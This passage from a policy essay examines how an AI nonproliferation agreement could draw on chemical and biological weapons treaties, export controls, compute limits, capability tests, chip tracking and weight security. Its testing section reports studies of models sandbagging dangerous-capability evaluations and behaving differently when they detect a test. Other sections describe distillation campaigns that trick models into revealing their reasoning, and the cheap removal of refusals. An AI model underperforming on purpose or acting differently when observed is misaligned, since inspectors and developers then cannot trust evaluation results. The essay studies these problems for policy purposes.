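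In March 2018, attackers used a Novichok on the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Dawn Sturgess, who had no connection to Skripal, died that summer after spraying her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the agent (Costanzi and Koblentz 2020, *Updating the CWC*). Novichoks weren't on the CWC's schedules at the time, but Chemistry World explained that the attack still violated the treaty because of the purpose test. The use of chlorine in Syria did too, though chlorine isn't on any schedule. Listing a chemical adds the right to monitor who makes it and who buys its ingredients. Alastair Hay, a toxicologist, told the magazine that inspectors track Schedule 1 chemicals down to the milligram.

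On 16 October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of chemicals to the Chemical Weapons Convention's Schedule 1 list, according to the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). Russia proposed three more. CBW Events (2019) reported that Russia and Burundi objected in April 2019 to the executive council's decisions on the two proposals, which sent both proposals to the full conference. Russia then suggested changes to its own proposal, which the American and British delegations welcomed, and members adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November, according to the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019). The additions, the first in the treaty's history, took effect in June 2020. Four months later, the OPCW reported that the nerve agent in the blood of Alexei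 Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, was similar to the new entries but not on the list.

### Germs: a purpose test alone

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention defines what is banned by its purpose and does not list specific agents. Members may never develop, make, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic [disease-preventing], protective or other peaceful purposes". They also may not have weapons or equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. The ban applies to agents and toxins whatever their origin or method of production, so it already covers a virus that someone designs next year with the help of an AI model.

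Because of this breadth, the treaty gives no figure for how much anthrax a vaccine laboratory may keep. The Soviet Union hid an enormous weapons programme inside an organisation that claimed to make medicines. Even an honest government can have trouble telling what the treaty allows. In 2001, *The New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb to study it. American officials called the work defensive, but government lawyers had disagreed about whether the treaty allowed it. Several countries have since drawn up national lists of dangerous germs, which give their laboratories a clearer rule than the treaty does.

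A purpose test would be harder to apply to AI than to chemicals and germs. The amount of a chemical or germ that someone holds often reveals their purpose, but a hospital and a criminal each need just one copy of a model's weights. The test also can't catch reckless developers, because their purpose is lawful. An AI agreement still needs a purpose test for criminals who misuse something that no list mentions, but the test can't be the only rule.

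### Intrusion software: a definition that caught the defenders

The most instructive attempt to define a dangerous software capability comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of exporting states that agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods, then license exports under their own laws. In December 2013, its 41 members added tools for "intrusion software" to the lists. European companies, including Italy's Hacking Team and the makers of FinFisher, had been selling spyware to governments that used it against dissidents and journalists.

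The drafters defined intrusion software by its technical behaviour. It had to be "specially designed or modified" to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. It also had to either extract or alter data, or change the "standard execution path" of a program so that it would run instructions from outside. Members controlled systems and software for the "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" intrusion software, along with the technology for developing it, which in export law includes know-how. They left the intrusion software itself uncontrolled, so a traveller with an infected laptop was not exporting controlled software.

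This description fits spyware, but also the everyday work of people who protect computers. A researcher who finds a flaw usually writes an exploit, code that takes advantage of the flaw, to prove it is real. Exploits often defeat countermeasures and change a program's execution path. If the researcher explained the exploit to a foreign software company so it could fix the flaw, the explanation could count as controlled technology. Security firms that break into their clients' networks by invitation use tools that generate and deliver exploits. The definition made no exception for a good purpose or for the consent of the computer's owner.

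#### The American draft and the repairs

In May 2015, the US Commerce Department published a draft rule that would have required companies to get a licence to send the controlled items anywhere except Canada, with almost none of the usual exceptions. The department planned to refuse most exports of tools that included or supported "zero-day" exploits, which use flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about. American law also treats sharing controlled know-how with a foreign national as an export, so an engineer might have needed a licence to discuss a bug with a foreign colleague.

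The department received more than 260 comments, most of them critical. Google wrote that it would have to request thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of licences. The department dropped the draft that summer, and in 2016 the United States asked the other members to renegotiate.

Members made the main correction in December 2017. The control on technology no longer applies to "vulnerability disclosure", meaning work with whoever is responsible for fixing a flaw, or to "cyber incident response", meaning exchanging the information needed to deal with an attack. Members also exempted software that only delivers updates, and narrowed "operation" and "communication with" to "command and control".

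The United States issued its rule in October 2021. Companies can export these tools to most destinations without a licence, with tighter conditions for government customers in countries the US government distrusts. This exception doesn't apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a computer system without the owner's permission. It took drafters eight years to add back the considerations of purpose and customer that the 2013 definition left out. The repairs cover only exports, so they don't protect security researchers from prosecution under hacking laws.

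The control had some use. In 2023, German prosecutors charged four former FinFisher managers with selling spyware to Turkey without an export licence. But separating spyware sellers from the people who defend against them took most of a decade, and AI models that find software flaws raise the same problem. A treaty that forbade any model able to find and exploit unknown flaws would deprive the people who repair those flaws of their best new tool.

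### Compute: a limit that inspectors can measure

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit AI models by capability. They chose compute because a developer can estimate the number of operations before training, but not what the model will be able to do. With a compute limit, inspectors don't have to judge motives. The Acheson-Lilienthal report of 1946 similarly proposed to keep dangerous nuclear activities out of national hands whatever their stated purpose.

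The draft sets three training limits and requires any cluster larger than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. The H100 is a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| Training compute | Rule in the draft | Time on 1,000 chips | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^22 FLOP | Developers must report the run in advance and get approval | 7 hours | 18 days |
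| Above 10^23 FLOP | Ban on further training of an existing model | 3 days | 6 months |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban on any training run | 29 days | 5 years |

The times assume that each chip sustains 4×10^14 FLOP a second, about 40% of an H100's advertised maximum, or about 3.5×10^19 FLOP a day. At that rate, a thousand chips reach 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days, and sixteen chips take about five years. Scher and colleagues get two years for the sixteen chips because they assume faster, less precise arithmetic and more efficient use of the chips.

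On either estimate, few people would try to break the 10^24 limit with a cluster small enough to escape monitoring. The 10^23 limit is more vulnerable because the same 16 chips would reach it in ten weeks to six months. Scher and colleagues counted 50 to 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025, and developers had released the weights of many of them, so an evader would have many models to build on. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, acknowledges that 16 chips is twice the number the book called clearly safe.

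The limits would also stop a great deal of lawful work. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 with about 3×10^24 FLOP, three times the draft's threshold for a ban. The coalition's technical body could grant exceptions for narrow uses. For approved runs above 10^22 FLOP, it would keep a list of permitted techniques, whereas the chemical schedules list what is restricted. A new technique would be off limits until the body approved it, so it couldn't escape control by being unlisted, as the Novichoks did, but all legitimate new techniques would be delayed too.

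#### What small clusters can still do

A limit on training does much less to stop people from inventing better methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) uses the original papers to estimate how much computing was needed for each of 36 innovations that went into DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that about half needed less computing capacity than eight H100s or, measured in total operations, less than about 10^21 FLOP. At the rate used above, eight H100s do 10^21 FLOP in under four days. The experiments behind the transformer took only 4×10^19 FLOP, which one H100 could do in little more than a day.

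Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size. But he notes that many ideas work in small experiments and then fail in large models, so researchers need more chips to find out which ones work at scale, and larger clusters are easier to detect. Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments that nobody published and innovations that companies kept secret. He found that the compute behind new innovations was multiplying by about 2.5 each year. If that continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s, and a limit on chips would slow research more than his historical figures suggest. Both men work for MIRI, which argues for restricting research as well as chips. This evidence supports that argument, and anyone who opposes research restrictions has to explain how compute limits would hold without them.

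#### Why a fixed limit wears out

A fixed limit of 10^24 operations restricts how much compute a developer can use, but the danger depends on what the developer can get out of that compute. If training efficiency triples every year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a model that takes 16 unmonitored chips five years to train when states sign the agreement would take the same chips about 200 days two years later, and 22 days after four years.

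Developers have already shown gains of this kind. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, while Meta used 30.8 million on better chips for the largest Llama 3.1 model, which performed about as well or worse. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure, but the gap is about as wide when measured in FLOP. Meta reported using 3.8×10^25. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and so imposes extra duties on its developer. Only Llama exceeded that threshold, so on compute alone the duties would not apply to V3, even though it performed at least as well.

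### Capability tests: good at proving danger, poor at proving safety

Testing a finished model is the most direct way to find out whether it has a dangerous capability. Testers might ask it to break into a practice network, or to correct mistakes in a laboratory procedure for growing a virus, and compare its results with those of human experts. Success proves that the model has the capability, even if it took little compute to train.

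Failing to get dangerous help from a model proves much less than succeeding. Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts and all of them fail. If the true success rate were 1%, this would still happen about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), so the testers can't confidently claim that the rate is below 1%. At that rate, a million similar attempts by the public could succeed 10,000 times. Even this calculation assumes that criminals would try the same things as the testers. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, object that tests for dangerous capabilities can't reveal kinds of failure that nobody has thought of.

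Users can also make a model more capable after it has been tested. In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues found that better prompts, added tools and a little extra training often improved a model as much as training it with five times as much compute. These additions usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

The model itself may also give misleading results. Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed in 2024 that developers could make models do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while still doing well on ordinary tests. A developer could do this to get past an inspector. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading models could often distinguish a test from real use, though less reliably than people could. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, inspectors can't use the results to predict how it will behave in use.

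The effect of a rule therefore depends on whether inspectors or developers carry the burden of proof. If inspectors must prove that a model is dangerous before they can restrict it, they will miss some dangerous models. Requiring developers to prove that a model is safe would ban every capable model, because no current test can prove this. Anthropic took a middle course when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not established that the model could give serious help with biological or chemical weapons, but it could no longer rule this out, so it strengthened its security and the model's safeguards. An agreement could use the same trigger, but governments would need to define what "ruling out" requires, or each company would set its own standard.

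Another drawback of testing for a nonproliferation agreement is that it can't begin until the model exists. By the time testers discover that the model is dangerous, somebody may have copied the weights. The tests can also cause harm, as in the break-in at Hugging Face during OpenAI's safety exercise.

### Moving the line as the technology changes

Al Ramiah and colleagues would therefore keep compute as the trigger and use capability tests to adjust it. Whenever a new model that used less compute matched an older model's scores on a broad set of tests, regulators would lower the limit. They would only need to measure general progress, not find every dangerous ability. They would still need a wide safety margin because current tests are imprecise.

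An agreement would also need a quick way to change its rules. The Novichok amendments took nearly 20 months from first proposal to entry into force. If efficiency tripled each year, developers could by then reach the same capability with about a sixth of the compute, so a compute limit would restrict them much less. The European Commission can update the AI Act's thresholds without a new law. The MIRI draft would be faster still, because the head of the technical body could change a limit immediately if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. In the earlier version of the draft, approval required a majority of a 15-member council. In the later one, either the United States or China could let a tighter limit lapse by withholding its consent.

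## Controlling chips, model weights and know-how

A ban on a capability is easier to enforce if people can't get what they need to build it. Supplier countries have applied this idea to nuclear and chemical goods since the 1970s, and their procedure now has five steps:

1. They choose an input that is scarce and hard to replace.
2. They agree on a common list, so that a buyer who fails in one country can't simply order from another.
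3. Each government requires exporters to get a licence before they transfer a listed item.
4. The exporter and the government make an end-user check, an inquiry into who will receive the item and for what use.
5. A catch-all rule covers everything else. An exporter needs a licence even for an unlisted item if it knows, or its government warns it, that the buyer may misuse it.

Like the general-purpose criterion in the Chemical Weapons Convention, the catch-all rule covers items that nobody thought to list. However, it applies only when the buyer is under suspicion.

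### What the nuclear and chemical suppliers learned

India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor, which gave exporters of nuclear technology reason to distrust their customers. They also had reason to distrust each other, because any supplier that refused a sale could lose it to a competitor. France, which had not joined the NPT, was preparing to sell South Korea and Pakistan plants that separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. Seven suppliers, including France and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975 and published common guidelines in 1978. Members of this Nuclear Suppliers Group export listed items only under IAEA inspection safeguards and limit sales of the most sensitive technology. After heavy American pressure, the South Korean sale collapsed in 1976 and France backed out of the Pakistani one in 1978.

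Pakistan built a bomb anyway by switching to enriching uranium in centrifuges and buying the parts separately. Many of the parts were ordinary industrial goods that no list covered. The suppliers agreed on a list of dual-use goods only in 1992, after inspectors found that Iraq had equipped a secret nuclear programme largely with Western machinery.

Iraq had also bought the ingredients of its chemical weapons from Western companies. When United Nations investigators confirmed in 1984 that chemical weapons had been used against Iran, several governments restricted exports of the ingredients, but each had its own list. Australia proposed a common list, and in 1985 15 governments held the first meeting of what became the Australia Group. The group formed too late to stop Iraq, which killed thousands of Kurds with chemical weapons at Halabja in 1988. Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader, sold Iraq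 more than a thousand tonnes of thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas. In 2005, a Dutch court convicted him of complicity in war crimes. The Australia Group adopted a catch-all rule in 2002, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group did the same two years later.

#### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of the European enrichment company Urenco. He took centrifuge designs and the names of the parts manufacturers back to Pakistan, whose nuclear programme used both. From the late 1980s, he and his partners sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

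The network ordered thousands of components for Libya from a Malaysian engineering company through a trading firm in Dubai. The Malaysian company said it thought the components were for the oil and gas industry. An end-user check would probably have found a real trading firm with a plausible customer, since no single order revealed a weapons programme. American and British intelligence officers uncovered the network by watching its members for years. In October 2003, officials diverted a ship to Italy and found the components on board, and Libya gave up its programme that December.

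The following year, the UN Security Council ordered every state to adopt export controls, because the network had used countries with weak controls. Malaysia passed a strategic trade law in 2010 but has since become a main route for AI chips to China.

### Chips: the easiest input to trace

AI chips are well suited to supply controls because they are physical goods with very few makers. But countries have no common list of which chips to control. The United States largely sets the rules alone and applies them abroad to chips that depend on American technology.

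American policy both loosened and tightened during 2026. In January, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for certain chips bound for China and began judging applications case by case, according to its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The change covers Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, a company may ship China no more than half the volume of a product that it ships to American customers for use in the United States. The Chinese buyer must also screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

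The November rule tightened controls on places where Chinese companies get chips indirectly. Exports of advanced chips to about 40 countries already needed a licence, and the rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Companies headquartered in the United States can avoid the licence requirement in the five new countries if they report on their chips.

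#### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can train a model without importing chips by renting time in a Malaysian data centre. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third a year later, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that rents large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or 21 other restricted countries. It can't avoid the rule by not asking who the data centre's customers are. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre won't provide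 enough information, the exporter must resolve this before shipping. The government can also require a licence by warning a company that a particular shipment poses an unacceptable risk, much as it would under a catch-all rule.

The threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the rate used earlier for the MIRI draft, that many chips would reach 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the draft's ban applies, in about 39 days. They could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run in four to five months. A company could therefore train a capable model while staying under the American limit, though not a frontier one. The limit applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones, so a company could also stay under it by renting smaller blocks of chips from several unconnected operators. That would work better for running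 models than for training a large one.

These rules sort customers mainly by where their parent company is headquartered. That is much easier to verify than a customer's purpose or precautions, but it is poor evidence of either. A careful Chinese hospital group faces the same limit as a reckless Chinese developer, while a reckless American developer faces none.

Ownership can be hard to verify too, because a blacklisted company can buy through a subsidiary. The United States wrote a rule to cover such affiliates, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended it for a year. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026 unless the government extended it.

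#### How many chips get through

Estimates of chip smuggling vary widely. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The *Financial Times* found that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached China in three months of 2025.

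The highest figure comes from SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the chip industry. It says more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, as AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reported in December. If an H100 with its share of server and cooling draws about 1.4 kilowatts, that would be roughly a million H100s, or fewer of the newer, more power-intensive models. SemiAnalysis gave this figure as a minimum, with no upper bound. The figure isn't limited to a single year, so it can be consistent with the lower estimate for 2024.

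Prosecutors have brought several large cases:

- In March 2026, they charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with helping to send at least $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. They allege that the group used fake equipment to deceive an American inspector, according to Choudhury (2026), in *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist*. The company's co-founder, one of the three, pleaded not guilty, as NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* notes.
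- In September, prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people over exports of Nvidia's B300, a much newer chip than the H100, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*.
- In October, American agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles, over servers worth more than $300 million. Prosecutors say he gave manufacturers papers naming customers in Malaysia and Singapore, then had freight companies send the servers on to China. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes one order of 27 H100 servers for $7.6 million.

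Lui's order comes to about $35,000 a chip, assuming the usual eight chips per server. At that price, the two American cases together would involve some 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number SemiAnalysis's figure implies. The comparison is rough, and the charges are still allegations. But if the true figure is at least half of SemiAnalysis's, most smuggled chips have not led to a public case of this size.

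#### Checking where a chip is

The accused in both American cases allegedly used false evidence about where the servers were. Belfield proposes making such deception harder with random audits and a registry that gives every advanced chip a unique number. Al Ramiah and colleagues would also verify a chip's location after its sale.

A trusted server can check a chip's location by timing its reply. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key that no other chip has. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets the answer within 10 milliseconds of sending the number, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away, so it can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,500 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the answer, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't make it arrive early. To cheat, the smuggler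 would have to extract the key and put it in a device in Malaysia. The smuggler could also disconnect the chip, but that would give inspectors a reason to visit.

The test shows roughly where a chip is, but not who is using it or for what. Hendrycks and colleagues consider the location feature an ordinary engineering problem. They list enforcing export controls and confirming that owners have scrapped old chips among the harder problems.

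Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require location verification on controlled chips. The White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location verification that July. Nvidia objected to compulsory kill switches and back doors, but later developed location software that customers can choose to install. By then, Chinese regulators had summoned the company over suspected back doors in a chip made for the Chinese market. A tracking feature that only the US government controls could therefore push lawful Chinese buyers towards Chinese-made chips. The November 2026 rule relies on customer records instead.

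### Model weights: easy to copy, possible to guard

Model weights are harder to control than chips because they are files. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and takes up about 700 gigabytes. A thief with access to the weights could copy them over a one-gigabit connection in about an hour and a half, then run the model on two H100 servers. The two servers together cost around half a million dollars in 2025, so chip controls would do little to stop a well-funded criminal from using a stolen model.

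The thief might use an employee's password, bribe someone who has access, or tamper with software the developer buys. Developers can protect the weights by keeping fewer copies, giving fewer people access, and using chips that keep the weights encrypted everywhere except inside the processor. They can also slow the connection. At a hundredth of the speed, the same theft would take six days, which gives staff time to notice. Chatbot users wouldn't be affected, because text needs very little bandwidth.

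In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND proposed five security levels, each defined by the attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's approximate budget |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Skilled individuals looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and employees who steal | $1 million |
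| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | $1 billion |

Belfield reported in September 2024 that no AI company had reached SL3. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted security measures meant to stop most criminal groups, but it did not claim that they would stop the most sophisticated state attackers. An agreement that only aims to keep weights from terrorists could reasonably require SL3. If it also aims to keep them from rival states, it needs to require SL5, which Nevo and colleagues thought would take years and help from national security agencies to reach.

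A licence rule stops a company from voluntarily sending its weights abroad, which security standards against theft do not. President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but it exempted open-weight models. The Commerce Department never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

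### Know-how: hardest to recall

Know-how includes training methods, the choice of data and knowing from experience what fails. It spreads through published papers and people who change jobs, and the state can't inspect what those people remember. For example, the designs and supplier names Khan took from the Netherlands were useful for decades.

Much of the basic knowledge is already public. OpenAI published details about GPT-3 in 2020, and Google published research in 2022 on how compute and data affect a model's performance. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) argues that most leading companies in the United States and China probably understand the general science behind recent progress. It recommends that companies publish more of this science, because secrecy now keeps governments and outside researchers from understanding how quickly AI is advancing.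 It makes an exception for recent breakthroughs that foreign companies lack.

Their argument suggests that a control on know-how should be narrow. It might cover a specific new training method, but treating every AI paper as sensitive would hamper safety research without taking anything away from people who already know the field. Even a narrow control would require someone to identify the dangerous method before it was published, often before anyone knew how well it worked at scale.

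Earlier attempts to control published knowledge went badly. In the 1990s, the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition and restricted its export. Supporters of PGP, an email encryption program, printed its source code in books, which they could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into a computer.

Governments have more success against people who take documents. In January 2026, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers to benefit China. Prosecutors could trace the files he had uploaded, but they would have had a much weaker case if he had joined a competitor and used only what he remembered.

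### Distillation: copying a model through its answers

A developer can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights, through a method called distillation. The developer sends the model many questions, saves the answers and trains a weaker model to reproduce them. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. It becomes a problem for supply control when a competitor does it secretly, because the competitor can use purchased access to copy some of the abilities that securing the weights was meant to protect.

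A model's step-by-step reasoning is especially valuable for training a weaker model to copy it, because it shows how to reach an answer. Developers therefore often hide or summarise this reasoning, and copiers try to trick the model into writing it out.

Anthropic doesn't sell access to its Claude models in China. It has accused Chinese companies of getting around this with false accounts, which they often reached through resellers known as "transfer stations". The figures below come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) and *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026).

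| Company | Exchanges with Claude | When |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Disclosed in February 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Disclosed in February 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Disclosed in February 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 |

The three companies in the February disclosure used about 24,000 false accounts between them. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or over 800 per account. When Anthropic banned one group of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed their customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as their own and kept exchanges for training.

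OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in a disclosure to a US House committee, according to Just Security. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

#### What the accused say, and how strong the evidence is

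DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed reported the February accusations. Alibaba did not immediately respond to the later ones, according to a Reuters report in Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The Chinese government rejected the American claims and threatened "countermeasures" if Washington used them to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

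Anthropic based its attributions on internet addresses, account data and, in February, some corroboration from other companies. Outsiders can't check most of this evidence, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and favours chip controls on China. Still, it gave specific counts and methods, and two other sources make similar accusations.

The agencies' advisory contains at least one error. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, long after the original versions of R1 and V3. The agencies may have meant later updates of R1 and V3, but neither GPT-5 nor Sonnet 4.5 had been released by mid-2025.

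The larger claim, that Chinese AI depends on distillation, is also unproven. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector as a whole. A count of exchanges doesn't show how much worse the resulting models would have been without them.

#### Why this matters for nonproliferation

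Anthropic's experiments suggest that distillation can transfer dangerous capabilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about biology or hacking, because better general reasoning helps with both. The original model's refusals and other safeguards don't transfer. If this finding holds up, a developer could block every dangerous question and still help a copier build a model that answers them.

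Anthropic argues that chip controls remain useful because large-scale distillation also takes chips. That's true, but distillation takes fewer chips than developing the same abilities from scratch, so the controls lose some of their effect. The agencies advise American companies to look for unusual patterns of use, share what they find, and quietly degrade their answers to suspected copiers. Degrading answers would also harm a legitimate customer whom the company suspected by mistake. None of these measures does much about copiers who buy records of other people's conversations.

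Even if the accusations are true, these companies wouldn't be criminal developers in the sense that matters for an agreement. Using false accounts may be fraud, but it doesn't show an intention to cause mass harm. A company's later conduct is better evidence, such as whether it tests the resulting model for dangerous capabilities before releasing the weights. American companies also train on other developers' models. Tom's Hardware noted a *South China Morning Post* claim that Thinking Machines, an American company, used models including Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data.

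### The dispute over open-weight release

Supply control can't restrain a developer who gives the weights away. Whether to allow such releases is one of the most contested questions in AI policy, because open-weight models have benefits that a company selling access to a closed model can't easily match.

Advocates of open-weight models emphasise that outside researchers can examine the models' internal workings, repeat each other's experiments and find faults that the developer missed or would rather not discuss. An open letter led by Nvidia argued that open weights support open science, though Fist and colleagues point out that developers of open models also disclose little about how they made them. Nvidia has a commercial interest in open weights, since people who run their own models need chips.

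Open weights also help smaller companies compete, because they can build a product without paying a rival for every use. The benefit can be greater for poorer countries. A university in Kenya can adapt an open-weight model to Swahili and run it on local machines, and a foreign company or government can't cut off its access. An agreement that prohibited open release would take this benefit away from countries that had little part in creating the danger. They might complain about restrictions that others wrote, as NPT members without nuclear weapons do.

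Critics answer that releasing a model's weights is permanent, whereas a company that discovers misuse of a closed model can still add filters, ban accounts or withdraw the model. Removing a model's refusals of harmful requests is also cheap. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues removed them from the largest version of Meta's Llama 2-Chat for less than $200.

Much of the disagreement is about what to compare open-weight models with. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024 that critics should measure marginal risk, meaning how much an open-weight model adds to what a criminal could already do with a search engine or other existing tools. They found that most studies of misuse had not done this. Their standard supports releasing many models, including most of those available at the time. It supports release less strongly once a model can do something that no freely available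 tool can, because the first release of that capability then accounts for nearly all of the added risk.

Developers may be able to remove some dangerous knowledge before release. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered material related to biological weapons out of the training data for several models. The models still lacked this knowledge after extensive further training on such material, and they did about as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tasks. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Filtering out hacking knowledge would also be much harder, because it overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to write and repair programs.

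A rule could allow open release by default and prohibit it only above a defined level of dangerous capability, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose for models as good as expert virologists. The developer would have to test the model before release with its refusals removed, because criminals would use that version. Most open models would remain unrestricted, but the rule would depend on capability tests, which are much better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe.

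#### American and Chinese policy

The US and Chinese governments have both encouraged open-weight models. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for American leadership in them, partly so that the rest of the world would build on American technology. China's State Council promoted open-source AI in a national plan the following month, and many of the leading Chinese models have open weights. By releasing weights openly, Chinese companies also win foreign users who might not trust a service run from China.

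China controls some AI know-how. In 2020, it added personalised recommendation algorithms to its list of technologies that need an export licence, which gave it a say in the sale of TikTok. It has not publicly applied a similar rule to the weights of its most capable language models.

American policymakers have discussed restricting Chinese open models, and a source at a leading Chinese laboratory told Nikkei Asia that developers there were worried about a ban, as Singh reported in November. A ban could keep the models out of American government offices and large companies, but it would not remove copies that people had already downloaded, and criminals would have little reason to obey it.

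## Inspecting states and answering violations

Export controls can't stop a state from using chips it already owns and engineers it already employs to break an agreement. The other members have to detect the cheating and decide how to respond. American officials first worked through this problem in 1946, when the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons.

### Proving intent, or reserving the work

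Most people who wanted to outlaw the bomb thought countries should promise to use atomic energy only for peaceful purposes, with inspectors to check. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, led a committee on the question, and its consultants, under David Lilienthal, concluded unanimously that this scheme would fail. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* points out that the work that leads to a power station and the work that leads to a bomb are nearly the same for much of the way. If countries could lawfully do that work, an inspector who found a reactor making plutonium would not have found a violation, and would still have to establish what the owner meant to do with the plutonium.

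The consultants also doubted that anyone could staff such an inspectorate. A single plant for enriching uranium by gaseous diffusion would need about 300 inspectors. They would have to question people as well as read instruments, and keep track of where scientists worked. Good physicists would not want a career auditing others, and inspectors who did no research would not recognise new ways to cheat. Each country would also suspect its rivals of cheating, and so have a reason to start a secret programme of its own.

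*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed giving the dangerous work to an international authority instead of individual countries. The authority would own the uranium mines, run the plants that made bomb material and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries could still do other research and run safer reactors under licence. If anyone else opened a uranium mine, the report would treat that as a "red light", whatever the owner said the ore was for.

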